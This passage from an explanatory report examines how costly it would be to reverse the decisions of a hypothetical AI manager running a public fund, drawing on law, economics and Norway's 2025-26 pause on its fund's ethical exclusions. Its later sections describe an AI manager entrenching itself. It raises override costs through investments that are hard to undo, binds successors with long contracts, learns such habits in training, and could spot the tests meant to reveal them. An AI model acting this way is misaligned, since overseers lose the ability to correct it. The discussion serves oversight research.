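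There is a good reason to hold the user to the contract under any of these theories. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that if the law always favoured whoever sent the agent, they could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones. Few suppliers would deal with an AI manager on those terms.

Contracts signed after the override are a harder problem. The overseers can instantly withdraw the AI manager's permission to sign, but suppliers may not hear about it for days. For human agents, the American rules distinguish actual authority, which is the permission an agent really has, from apparent authority, which is what outsiders reasonably believe the agent has because of how the company has behaved. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), withdrawing actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which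 lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent has permission.

If courts applied the same rule to the AI manager, a contract it signed after the override could still bind the fund if the supplier had no way of knowing about the override. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that people trying to escape an agent's contract commonly argue that the agent exceeded its authority, and apparent authority exists largely to defeat that argument. The fund might have a better defence if the law treated it as part of the government. People dealing with the American federal government, for example, generally cannot rely on apparent authority and must check what an official is actually allowed to sign.

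Under the model law, the answer would depend on whether the fund was still "using" a system it had ordered to stop. UNCITRAL lists several factors for a court to consider, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors could support different conclusions if the AI manager had ignored the order.

The overseers can avoid most of this uncertainty by telling every supplier about the override at once and disabling the AI manager's means of signing. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design can restrain an AI agent, arguably more than the law restrains a human agent. For instance, if the AI manager has to request each signature from a separate computer, the overseers can switch off that computer without the AI manager's cooperation.

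Some powers that the AI manager gave to others would remain after humans override it. Under the American rules, an owner generally cannot withdraw a power that it gave as security for a debt. If the AI manager borrowed money and gave the lender an irrevocable right to vote some of the fund's shares until the loan was repaid, the overseers could regain the votes only by repaying the loan or persuading the lender to give them up.

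## How delay shrinks what can be corrected

The overseers in the example override the AI manager after three years. If they had done so after one year, the manager would have committed 30 to the unwanted industry instead of 90. Much of that 30 would also have been easier to recover, because builders would still have been clearing sites and suppliers would have spent little of their own money.

People who have no contract with the fund also adapt to what it does. A college starts training technicians for the new industry, a town widens the road to the plant, and a haulage firm moves its depot next door. If the fund pulls out, it owes them nothing, but they still lose money and jobs. The longer the industry grows before the override, the more of them there are to oppose it.

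### A simple model of delay

Suppose money flows into the industry at a steady rate of m a year, and the override comes after T years. Suppose also that the fund can recover 90 percent of a brand-new commitment, and that this share shrinks by about 26 percent a year. For a commitment that is s years old, the recoverable share is then

0.9 × e<sup>−0.3s</sup>

Adding up commitments of every age from 0 to T gives the total that the fund can recover:

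3m × (1 − e<sup>−0.3T</sup>)

The fund loses the rest of the mT it committed. With m at 30, the results are:

| Override after | Committed | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 60 | 40.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 years | 90 | 53.4 | 36.6 |
| 5 years | 150 | 69.9 | 80.1 |

Extending the delay from one year to three multiplies the loss by about 5.5, because the fund has committed three times as much money and loses 41 percent of it instead of 22 percent. The percentage rises because the average commitment is 18 months old instead of six. One more month of delay adds about 0.8 to the loss after the first year and about 1.6 after the third. The fund can never recover more than 90, however long the overseers wait, so eventually almost all new spending adds to the loss.

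These parameters are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a fund like this, and its commitments would not all become harder to undo at the same rate. Delay hardly matters for shares, because the fund can sell a three-year-old purchase as easily as last week's. Specialized plant loses most of its resale value as soon as it is installed. The purchase guarantees come closest to the assumed curve. By the earlier calculation, cancelling them on the day of signing frees 13 of the 15, and cancelling after the supplier has spent 10 frees only 6.

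Changing the parameters shows what drives the result:

| Recoverable when new | Yearly decline in that share | Lost after 1 year | Lost after 3 years | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 26% | 6.7 | 36.6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 45% | 9.7 | 52.4 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 26% | 17.0 | 60.3 | 3.5 |

Delay multiplies the loss most when the money in a commitment is easy to recover at first and hard to recover later. If half the money becomes unrecoverable on the first day, an early override helps mainly by preventing the next commitment.

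### Collingridge's dilemma

Delay is expensive, so the overseers would like to act early, but at that point they have little evidence that anything is wrong. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too.

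Collingridge advised people to choose decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake and repair the damage quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small. Genus and Stirling collect his more practical advice in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He recommended keeping several options open and, when the cost of a remedy is unknown, preferring options with low fixed costs. Many small units are easier to correct than a few huge ones. His warning signs that a decision would be hard to correct were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He applied them to cases including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A large dam built by the fund would probably show all four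 signs, while a set of small general workshops would show none.

Some mistakes are also hard to detect because their effects seem to justify them. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true and the planners never find out whether a smaller system would have been enough. The same could easily happen to the imagined fund because it owns many of its own customers. If the companies it controls buy the new industry's output, sales will look healthy whether or not anybody else wants it.

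Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes are certain, but they might be too small or too rare to justify the expense. Croy also points out that every decision closes some options and opens others, so "keep your options open" helps only people who can predict which options they will want. He settles for a milder rule, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct.

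This objection is weaker for a fund than it was for the first car makers. The overseers may have no idea which industry they will regret, but appraisers can already tell them roughly what a chemical works or a forklift would sell for.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on what happened earlier, not only on present conditions. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) explains that the inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to this layout while trying to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. Other mechanisms had removed the problem within about twenty years, but by then typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Makers of rival machines adopted the layout because they could rearrange their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn their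 skill.

David attributes this result to a combination of three conditions: the parts of the system had to fit each other, the system became cheaper to use as more people joined, and people could not easily reverse their investments in it. A new vehicle fuel could meet all three, since engines, filling stations and mechanics' skills would have to suit it. The early lead can be tiny. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

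*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the process mathematically. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. In the version that Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, users get 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each person who has already adopted the one they choose.

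At first all users follow their own preference, and the lead drifts back and forth like a running count of heads minus tails. But once A is more than 20 users ahead, its popularity adds more than 2 to its value, so even people who prefer B choose A. From then on, A's lead grows with every new user.

Waiting makes technology A's lead over B harder to correct. When A is 21 users ahead, paying each new user of B slightly more than 0.1 would win back the people who prefer B. When A is 100 ahead, the payment has to exceed 8. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) adds that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has little room for error, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

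In the model, a technology needs a lucky run of arrivals to get 21 adopters ahead. An AI manager that controls thousands of companies could create that lead in a week by having 21 of them adopt the technology.

### The critics of lock-in

Arthur also gave an example in which everybody ends up worse off. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B is worth only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. Each new user chooses A because it is better at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if users had adopted it instead.

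In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) answer that somebody could make money by preventing this. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the cost later. Users who expected many others to follow would choose B from the start, and a large firm could switch without waiting for anyone.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous examples. David cited American navy experiments in which the time saved by August Dvorak's rival keyboard covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days. They found that Dvorak had supervised the navy study, and that other studies showed little or no advantage. Betamax, the video format that supposedly lost to an inferior rival, had a two-year head start over VHS, but its early tapes were too short for a film. Buyers quickly switched to VHS because it suited them better, so the market was evidently not stuck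 with its first choice.

Puffert replies that the critics never dealt with David's explanation that QWERTY first won because schools and manuals taught touch-typing on it before they taught it on others. He also points out that people choosing a new technology usually can't foresee how well each option will turn out, so nobody knows which one to subsidize.

Much of this dispute does not affect the overseers, because the AI manager's investment can be costly to reverse even if nobody could have known better. In an earlier paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people often make durable choices that seem sensible at the time but that they later regret. They doubt only that markets often stay with a mistake that somebody could feasibly have avoided or corrected. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*,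 similarly insists that path dependence does not by itself mean that a market has failed.

An avoidable mistake may go uncorrected in an economy dominated by one owner. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident that such mistakes get corrected outside private markets. They write that where the state controls the proceeds of production, people who would gain from a change may have no enforceable way to pay for it, so poor outcomes could last a long time. Similarly, an entrepreneur with a better technology might need suppliers, customers and finance that the fund controls. The fund would probably be slower than separate firms to discover a mistake, but quicker to fix one it admits to, because it can order all its companies to switch at once, a change that thousands of separate firms could not coordinate.

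### Industries that stay after the price falls

Private firms that followed the fund into the industry may also stay after it leaves. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) shows how hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone, arises when firms can't recover the cost of entering a market.

Suppose a firm can make a product for 10 a unit, but must first spend 40 on equipment for each unit of annual capacity. It can't resell the equipment. At an interest rate of 2.5 percent, interest on the 40 adds 1 a year. If the firm knew the price would never change, it would enter at any price above 11 and leave at any price below 10.

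Suppose the price moves unpredictably, by about 10 percent in a typical year. Under Dixit's model, the firm enters only when the price reaches about 14.7, because waiting can help it avoid investing just before a fall. Once in, it leaves only when the price drops to about 7.7. It tolerates losses because leaving would mean paying another 40 to return if the price recovered. Dixit found that the gap between entry and exit prices is significant even when sunk costs are small.

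If the product used to sell for 12 and the AI manager's purchases push the price up to 15, private firms enter the market. After the override, the price returns to 12. No new firm would enter at that price, but the existing ones have no reason to leave. The industry therefore stays larger, at least until the equipment wears out and the owners must decide whether to replace it. To shrink it sooner, the overseers would have to push the price below 7.7 or pay firms to close.

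### Noticing, agreeing and acting

The delay before an override takes effect is the time the overseers need to notice that something may be wrong, agree on what to do, and get the order carried out. In the simple model, cutting a month from any of these steps has the same effect.

An AI manager could help its overseers notice problems much sooner. It could give them a complete list of the fund's commitments every morning, including promises that have not yet cost anything, with the estimated cost of leaving each one. Human staff might take weeks to assemble the same list. But even an honest AI manager can report only the problems it recognizes. If it has misjudged the industry, its reports will probably contain the same misjudgment. A dishonest manager could also leave things out.

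Agreeing that an investment was a mistake may take longer. The AI manager might rely on patterns across millions of transactions that no committee can follow, so the overseers could see what it bought and still not know whether it had made a mistake or noticed something they had missed. Several years of good returns would make it harder for a sceptic to persuade the others. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern that errors survive when the people checking a technology have no independent view of it. Overseers would be in that position if their only analysts worked through the AI manager.

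*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests some ways AI systems might eventually be easier to check than people. Supervisors could test a system in many simulated situations before trusting it with a real one, and perhaps read its reasoning directly. They could use such tests to find out how the AI manager would respond to a fall in demand before one happens.

Overseers could carry out the order faster if the AI manager were obedient and had exit plans ready, but they would still have to instruct company boards and negotiate with suppliers. If they have let the human investment staff go, they may also need help from the AI they just overruled to undo its decisions.

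Suppose that, with human managers, it takes 24 months to notice a problem, nine to agree on a response and three to act, or 36 months in all. An AI manager might cut the time to notice to 12 months and the time to act to almost nothing, but double the time needed to agree. The total delay would fall to 30 months, and the loss in the model would fall from 36.6 to 27.5. But if the AI manager also committed money twice as fast, the loss would be 55. To keep it at 36.6, the overseers would then have to cut the total delay to about 23 months.

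If the AI manager committed the entire 90 in one year and the overseers stopped it at the end of that year, the model gives a loss of only 20, because all the commitments would be newer. Fast spending becomes a problem when the overseers' inquiries and votes take as long as before, which is a reason to limit how much the AI manager can commit between reviews.

### Whether AI could make lock-in permanent

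Economic lock-in usually weakens with time. Machines wear out, contracts expire, and new inventions give people a reason to abandon old standards. Some standards, such as railway gauges, outlast the equipment that first used them, but people can still change them if they are willing to pay.

Finnveden and colleagues make the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

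Their argument starts from the ways institutions change today. People die, successors want different things, and written instructions become ambiguous. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals in many places and use error correction to keep them intact. It could put hard questions to a fresh copy of the original system. It could also have many copies decide independently and follow the majority, so that a random change in one copy would not affect the decision.

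The claim depends on strong conditions. Someone would first have to learn how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals. For the longest periods, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, although they think less effort might be enough.

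The imagined fund meets few of these conditions, because it covers only one country and its AI manager obeys overrides. In the scenario Finnveden and colleagues describe, an institution stops people from changing course, so waiting for the machines to wear out would not help. The fund would move toward that scenario if the AI manager gained control over who could overrule it.

The same methods could also protect the overseers' authority. Finnveden and colleagues include keeping future decisions democratic among the goals such an institution could preserve. An AI manager built to keep that goal would still accept an override decades later, even if its investment strategy had changed many times.

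## How the cost of reversal changes what overseers and managers do

Overseers who can override the AI manager at any time may still be right to leave many of its mistakes alone. Let L be the harm a mistake will do from now on if nobody corrects it, and let C be the cost of correcting it. A correction is worthwhile only if

L > C

Suppose the AI manager has made ten mistakes. The smallest will do 2 units of harm, the next 4, and so on up to 20, for a total of 110. The table shows what sensible overseers would do if every mistake cost the same to reverse.

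| Cost of each reversal | Mistakes worth reversing | Harm from the rest | Spent on reversals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| 15 | 3 | 56 | 45 | 101 |
| 25 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The overseers have the same legal authority in every row, but at a reversal cost of 25 it is worth nothing to them.

Overseers are more hesitant to reverse an investment when they are unsure it is a mistake. If they think there is a 60 percent chance that it is, they should reverse it only if 0.6 × L > C, where L is the loss they would avoid by reversing a mistake and C is the cost of reversal. If C is 12, L has to exceed 20, and the threshold is higher still if they count what they would lose by reversing a good investment. They could wait for better evidence, but older commitments are usually harder to undo, so C may rise in the meantime.

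A high C also weakens the override as a threat. If C is 15, overseers who do this calculation have little reason to override a manager that favours one supplier at a cost of 14 to the country. Overseers could deter such favouritism by building a reputation for overriding even at a loss, but they would have to bear some of those losses to be believed.

C should include only losses that the order itself causes. The unfinished plant in the earlier example would be worth 35 when complete. Selling it unfinished leaves the fund 25 short of what it spent, but only 5 worse off than finishing it would. If the finished plant would also do 8 of harm to a river, the overseers should cancel it, because 8 is more than 5. Overseers who compared the 8 with the 25 would finish it.

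### Defending an earlier decision

People often let money that is already gone affect their decisions, particularly if they chose to spend it. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) tested whether people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. He had 240 business students play executives of an invented company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, learned that it had done well or badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money, while the other groups averaged less than $10 million. Staw's explanation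 was that people spend more to justify what they have already done.

The effect does not always appear. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, repeated Staw's experiment three times and ran four similar tests with marketing decisions. They found little sign of it among 365 participants. But *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), by Sleesman and colleagues, combined several decades of research and found that personal responsibility tends to increase escalation. The tendency is probably real, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular committee will do.

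Outside the laboratory, *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may judge the loans more clearly, but they also gain by blaming early losses on their predecessors.

Delegating to an AI manager could weaken this bias, because the overseers did not choose the industry and so are more like the students who inherited somebody else's decision. But they probably chose the AI manager, and may have defended its results in public for three years. An override would then look like an admission that they had trusted the wrong system. Newly appointed overseers would find it easier to order one.

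### Norway suspends its exclusions

Norway has argued for the past year over whether a holding can be too large for its public fund to give up on ethical grounds. The finance ministry appoints a Council on Ethics, which from 2004 to 2025 recommended excluding companies that make certain products, such as tobacco, or that contribute to serious abuses. The ministry made the final decisions until 2015, when Norges Bank, the central bank, took over. *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* records that the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice from then until the end of 2025. The Council was supposed to assess companies on ethical grounds, independently of financial and political considerations, so in the terms used above it estimated L and left out C.

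In August 2025 Norges Bank excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar, four Israeli banks and the parent company of one of those banks from Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank saw an unacceptable risk that the companies were contributing to serious human rights violations in war, according to European Pensions' *Norges Bank makes further exclusions amid scrutiny over GPFG's Israeli investments*. It objected that Israel used Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The fund sold $2.4 billion of Caterpillar shares, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*.

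Caterpillar sells bulldozers to builders all over the world, so the same reasoning might apply to other companies with general-purpose products. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft provide services to the Israeli government, and politicians worried that the Council would object to them next. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said that the Caterpillar decision risked becoming a "template". Bloomberg Law's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that the decision had raised fears of a forced sale of technology shares worth up to $230 billion.

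On 4 November 2025 parliament voted by 85 to 17 to pause the exclusions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025), the aim was to reduce the risk that the fund would have to sell its holdings in the technology giants. The finance ministry put the pause into effect three days later. In its letter, Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025), the ministry told the Council to stop recommending exclusions and Norges Bank to stop deciding on them until Norway has a new ethical framework. The bank can still talk to companies, vote its shares, and sell within its ordinary investment mandate.

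Cecilie Hellestveit, a member of the Council, resigned in protest. She argued that the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg Law's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). Parliament acted on a fear of what the Council might recommend, so nobody can be sure whether she or Parliament was right.

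### What a sale would have cost

Selling the shares would probably have been the cheapest part. The fund owns 1.5 percent of the average listed company. If it owned that much of each technology company, and selling 1 percent of a company lowers its share price by about 1 percent, prices would have fallen by 1.5 percent by the end of the sale. The average share would have sold for about half that much below its starting price, so the fund would have lost $1.7 billion on $230 billion of shares, less than a thousandth of its value. A hurried sale would have cost more, but the ethical rules did not require the fund to sell everything in a week.

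Not owning the companies afterwards was a bigger worry. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that Stoltenberg said excluding some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund. An index fund buys nearly everything in proportion to its market value, so that its return stays close to the market's. LO (2026), Norway's trade union confederation, notes in a report on the fund's responsible management that six big technology companies typically make up around 20 percent of global share indices. A fund that left them out could do much better or much worse than the market.

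The $230 billion was about 11 percent of the fund. Selling those shares would leave the fund about $23 billion poorer after a year if they beat whatever it bought instead by 10 percentage points, and $23 billion richer if they lagged by 10 points. Stoltenberg presumably expected a loss, but past exclusions had cost little. LO cites the fund manager's own estimate that all exclusions together lowered the return on the fund's share index by 0.03 percentage points a year between 2006 and 2025. Exclusions for bad conduct raised it by 0.01 points. But none of those exclusions removed close to a tenth of the fund.

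A fund that had never owned the shares would also risk missing good returns, so this risk is not a reversal cost.

Retaliation by the United States was a separate fear. The State Department said it was "very troubled" by the Caterpillar decision, and a Republican senator suggested tariffs on Norway. More than half of the fund is invested in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*. In the same article, Norway's central bank governor, Ida Wolden Bache, says that some choices might strengthen confidence in the fund at home but weaken its position abroad. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) also warns that others may see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy and react. The risk of retaliation depends much more on whom a sale offends than on its size, since the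 Caterpillar shares were only about a thousandth of the fund.

### "Too big to exclude"

The government appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, to propose new rules. The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026 (Norwegian government, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches, summarizes the main proposals. The Council would still assess whether a company posed a serious ethical risk but would no longer recommend what to do about it. Norges Bank would decide, normally trying to influence the company first and excluding it only if that failed.

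The committee also wants financial considerations to outweigh ethical ones in some cases because, it argues, extensive exclusions could limit the fund's choices and weaken its long-term return (Tveitdal, 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*). Under the proposal, Norges Bank would therefore weigh C as well as L.

Under the committee's proposal, before excluding a company, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, objects that this would make the largest companies "too big to exclude". The committee doesn't say how large a company must be before diversification becomes a concern, so the bank would have wide discretion. The companies whose power most needs checking would be the hardest to exclude. LO made much the same complaint in May, before the committee reported.

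Schjerva treats the fear of retaliation as a second problem. The committee proposes that the bank also weigh possible political reactions, including a loss of access to foreign markets, citing the American response over Caterpillar. A government could then protect its companies just by making a believable threat. Small countries can't threaten much, so their companies would get less protection.

Under another proposal, which could matter just as much, selling general-purpose products would normally no longer be a reason to exclude a company, even if a customer used them for serious abuses. This would probably cover both bulldozers and cloud computing, whatever the size of the company, and it narrows the grounds for exclusion without any argument about cost.

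The proposals go to public consultation before the government decides which to adopt, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

Norway's experience does show that an expected cost can deter people from using a power. Lawmakers suspended the exclusion of companies from the fund partly because they feared one very expensive case, and the suspension also stopped cheap exclusions. The size of a holding limits the fund's ordinary sales too. In 2025 the fund sold out of 58 companies because of financial risks linked to issues such as the environment. LO notes that such sales involve only relatively small holdings, because the fund may not deviate far from its index.

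But little of the feared cost came from undoing a purchase. Someone could support the pause because they think the fund should own technology shares, without believing that past purchases had trapped anyone. The imagined fund would face a different mix of costs. Market impact alone could take several percent of the value of what it sold, and it might recover a third of what it spent on unwanted plant. If an owner with small stakes in easily traded companies can persuade itself not to sell, an owner of half-built chemical works will do so even more easily.

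### Managers who make themselves expensive to replace

If overseers hesitate when C is high, a manager who wants to stay has a reason to raise C. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled this in *Management Entrenchment* (1989) using manager-specific investments, which are assets worth more under the present manager than under anyone else. For example, a manager who knows railways may keep buying them when the company would do better to invest elsewhere.

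Suppose a company has 20 to invest, and a rival manager would run the rest of the business better, adding 5 to its value.

| | General investment | Specialized investment |
|---|---|---|
| Worth under the present manager | 24 | 22 |
| Worth under the rival | 24 | 12 |
| Value with the rival, including the extra 5 | 29 | 17 |
| The board's best choice | Replace the manager | Keep the manager |

The current manager makes the specialized investment, and the board sensibly keeps the manager. Shareholders end up with 22 when they could have had 29. The manager can also demand up to 5 in extra pay before replacement becomes the better deal. An auditor would see only that 20 had grown to 22, because nobody tried the alternative that would have produced 29.

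This works only if the investment is hard to reverse. If the rival could sell the specialized asset for 20, the company would be worth 25 after the change, and the board would go ahead.

An AI manager could produce the same situation by building a network of plants that only its software can coordinate. Each plant might earn a decent return, but overseers considering an override would find that human staff could run the network only at a heavy loss. They might then leave the AI manager in charge.

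### Binding a successor

Somebody who is certain to lose power can still limit what their successor does with it. *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a government that wants low public spending and expects its successor to want more. The government can't forbid the spending, but it can limit it by borrowing and leaving the successor with the debt.

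Suppose the first government wants to spend 30 and its successor wants to spend 50. With no debt, the successor taxes 50 and spends it all. If it inherits debt payments of 10, it would have to tax 60 to keep spending 50. Taxes do more damage the higher they are, so it might settle for taxes of 54 and spending of 44. By leaving debt, the first government has moved its successor's spending closer to 30 without any legal power over it.

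Borrowing more makes taxes too low now and too high later, which the first government also dislikes. A conservative government therefore does it only if it is stubborn, meaning that it cares enough about future spending to accept this waste. Conversely, a government that likes public spending has a reason to leave less debt to a thrifty successor.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (2001), Per Pettersson-Lidbom tested both predictions on Swedish local governments between 1974 and 1994. When they were more likely to lose the next election, right-wing governments borrowed more and left-wing governments borrowed less. Elections are uncertain and many other things influence local finances, but carelessness with money among worried politicians would not easily explain why the two groups responded in opposite ways.

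An AI manager could use long contracts as the conservative government used debt, to limit what a successor could spend. The fund earns about 50 a year. If the AI manager had promised 30 of that each year to suppliers for the next 20 years, its overseers could replace it tomorrow and still have only 20 a year to direct.

The manager in Shleifer and Vishny's model wants to keep the job, while the government in Persson and Svensson's model cares about what happens after it leaves office. An AI manager could care about what happens after its removal without wanting to keep the job. If its goal were to build up a particular industry, it might accept being switched off, provided the industry kept growing. Overseers who tested only whether it accepted shutdown would not detect that goal.

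### Whether an AI manager would do the same

Nobody has tested whether an AI that manages investments would prefer ones that are hard to reverse. Such a preference could arise in at least three ways, which require different remedies.

The AI manager might work out that an override would hurt its goal. Suppose a flexible portfolio scores 10 on that goal if nobody interferes, while a dam scores 9, and an override reduces either score to 0. The overseers have a 50 percent chance of overriding the flexible portfolio, but the cost of abandoning the dam cuts that chance to 10 percent. The flexible portfolio then averages 5 and the dam 8.1, so the manager builds the dam. It can do this without disobeying an order or lying. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility rules out manipulating the programmers, but it is unclear whether choosing an asset for its effect on their incentives would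 count as manipulation.

To remove this motive, Hudson proposes a training method that scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the AI could prevent updates to that goal without giving anything up. The AI pursues the score for its current step and doesn't plan to raise later scores. An action therefore earns nothing extra for making correction less likely. In the example, the flexible portfolio scores 10 and the dam 9, so the manager chooses the flexible portfolio. Hudson proves that goals built this way also lead the AI to allow overrides in the middle of an action.

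The method would not necessarily make the manager careful about reversal costs. If the dam were worth 11 when left alone, it would score 11 against 10, and the manager would build it even if the overseers were likely to want the money back. A manager that ignores the chance of an override has no motive to obstruct one or to keep its cost down. In Hudson's experiments, which used simple navigation puzzles and language models writing code, the systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal while still performing well. A dam that influences its overseers' choices three years later is a harder case.

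Training could also produce the same behaviour without any such calculation. Suppose developers train an AI manager on the returns it earns while in charge, and end the exercise when somebody replaces it. Versions that happen to build networks only they can run will stay in charge longer and collect more reward, so training will strengthen that habit. The losses from dismantling the network come after the exercise ends, so they don't reduce the reward.

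Some evidence suggests that training can make a model more inclined to do whatever earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred different behavior from its users or developers. Later versions more often followed the grader's preferences. The experiment did not involve investments, and following a grader's preferences is very different from making oneself hard to replace. But the result suggests that developers should be careful about what the grader measures. If it measures returns but not what the assets would fetch under new management, overseers cannot assume that the AI manager will take that value into account.

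An AI manager may buy assets that are hard to sell even if it has no interest in keeping its own position. Investors often expect a higher return on such assets to compensate for the inconvenience. Economists disagree about how large this extra return is, but a fund that rarely needs cash is well placed to collect it. At 5 percent a year, 100 grows to 265 in 20 years, and at 6 percent it grows to 321. An obedient manager told to maximize 20-year returns would fill the fund with forests, pipelines and private companies if it believed that they paid the extra percentage point.

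Such a manager would be making an error if its instructions left out overrides. Suppose the overseers have a 5 percent chance of changing course in any year, and exiting one of these assets early loses 30 percent of its value. The expected loss is 1.5 percent a year, which is more than the extra return. The manager would still have followed its instructions, and its reports would show excellent results until the first override.

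The resulting portfolios could look identical, so overseers could not tell from the fund's holdings alone which explanation was right. They could learn more from a comparison like the one in the Swedish study, giving copies of the AI manager the same choices but telling some that a replacement is coming next year and others that no change is planned. If the copies that expect to lose control choose more investments that are hard to reverse, they are probably protecting their position or their plans. A manager that only wants the extra return has no reason to do that, and might well choose fewer, since an early sale would cost the fund money. A habit learned in training might persist whatever the copies are told, so finding no difference would not rule it out.

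A capable AI manager might also recognize the test and choose its assets accordingly. But overseers can estimate and limit how much of its portfolio would be hard to reverse without knowing why it chose those assets.

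## What it is worth paying to stay able to change course

A limit on hard-to-reverse assets costs the fund money, because some of the best investments are specialized plants and long contracts. The overseers therefore need a way to judge how much return to give up. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the 1970s as option value, the gain from being able to choose later, after learning more.

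### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop a natural area that nobody could restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers concluded that a planner who may learn more about the benefits should sometimes delay an irreversible project, even if waiting is costly.

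Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), starts from two features of most investments: the firm cannot get its money back, and it can wait to invest until it knows more about prices and costs.

Suppose a plant costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances. The fund will learn which after a year. If it builds now, it also earns 8 during that year. Ignoring interest, it has three choices:

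| Choice | Gain if worth 160 | Gain if worth 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now with no way out | 68 | −32 | 18 |
| Wait, and build only on good news | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Build now with a right to recover 90 | 68 | −2 | 33 |

Building now with no way out is profitable on average, but waiting is better. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the rule that one should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The information is worth 20, because half the time it lets the fund avoid a loss of 40. Deferring costs 8, so waiting is better by 12 on average.

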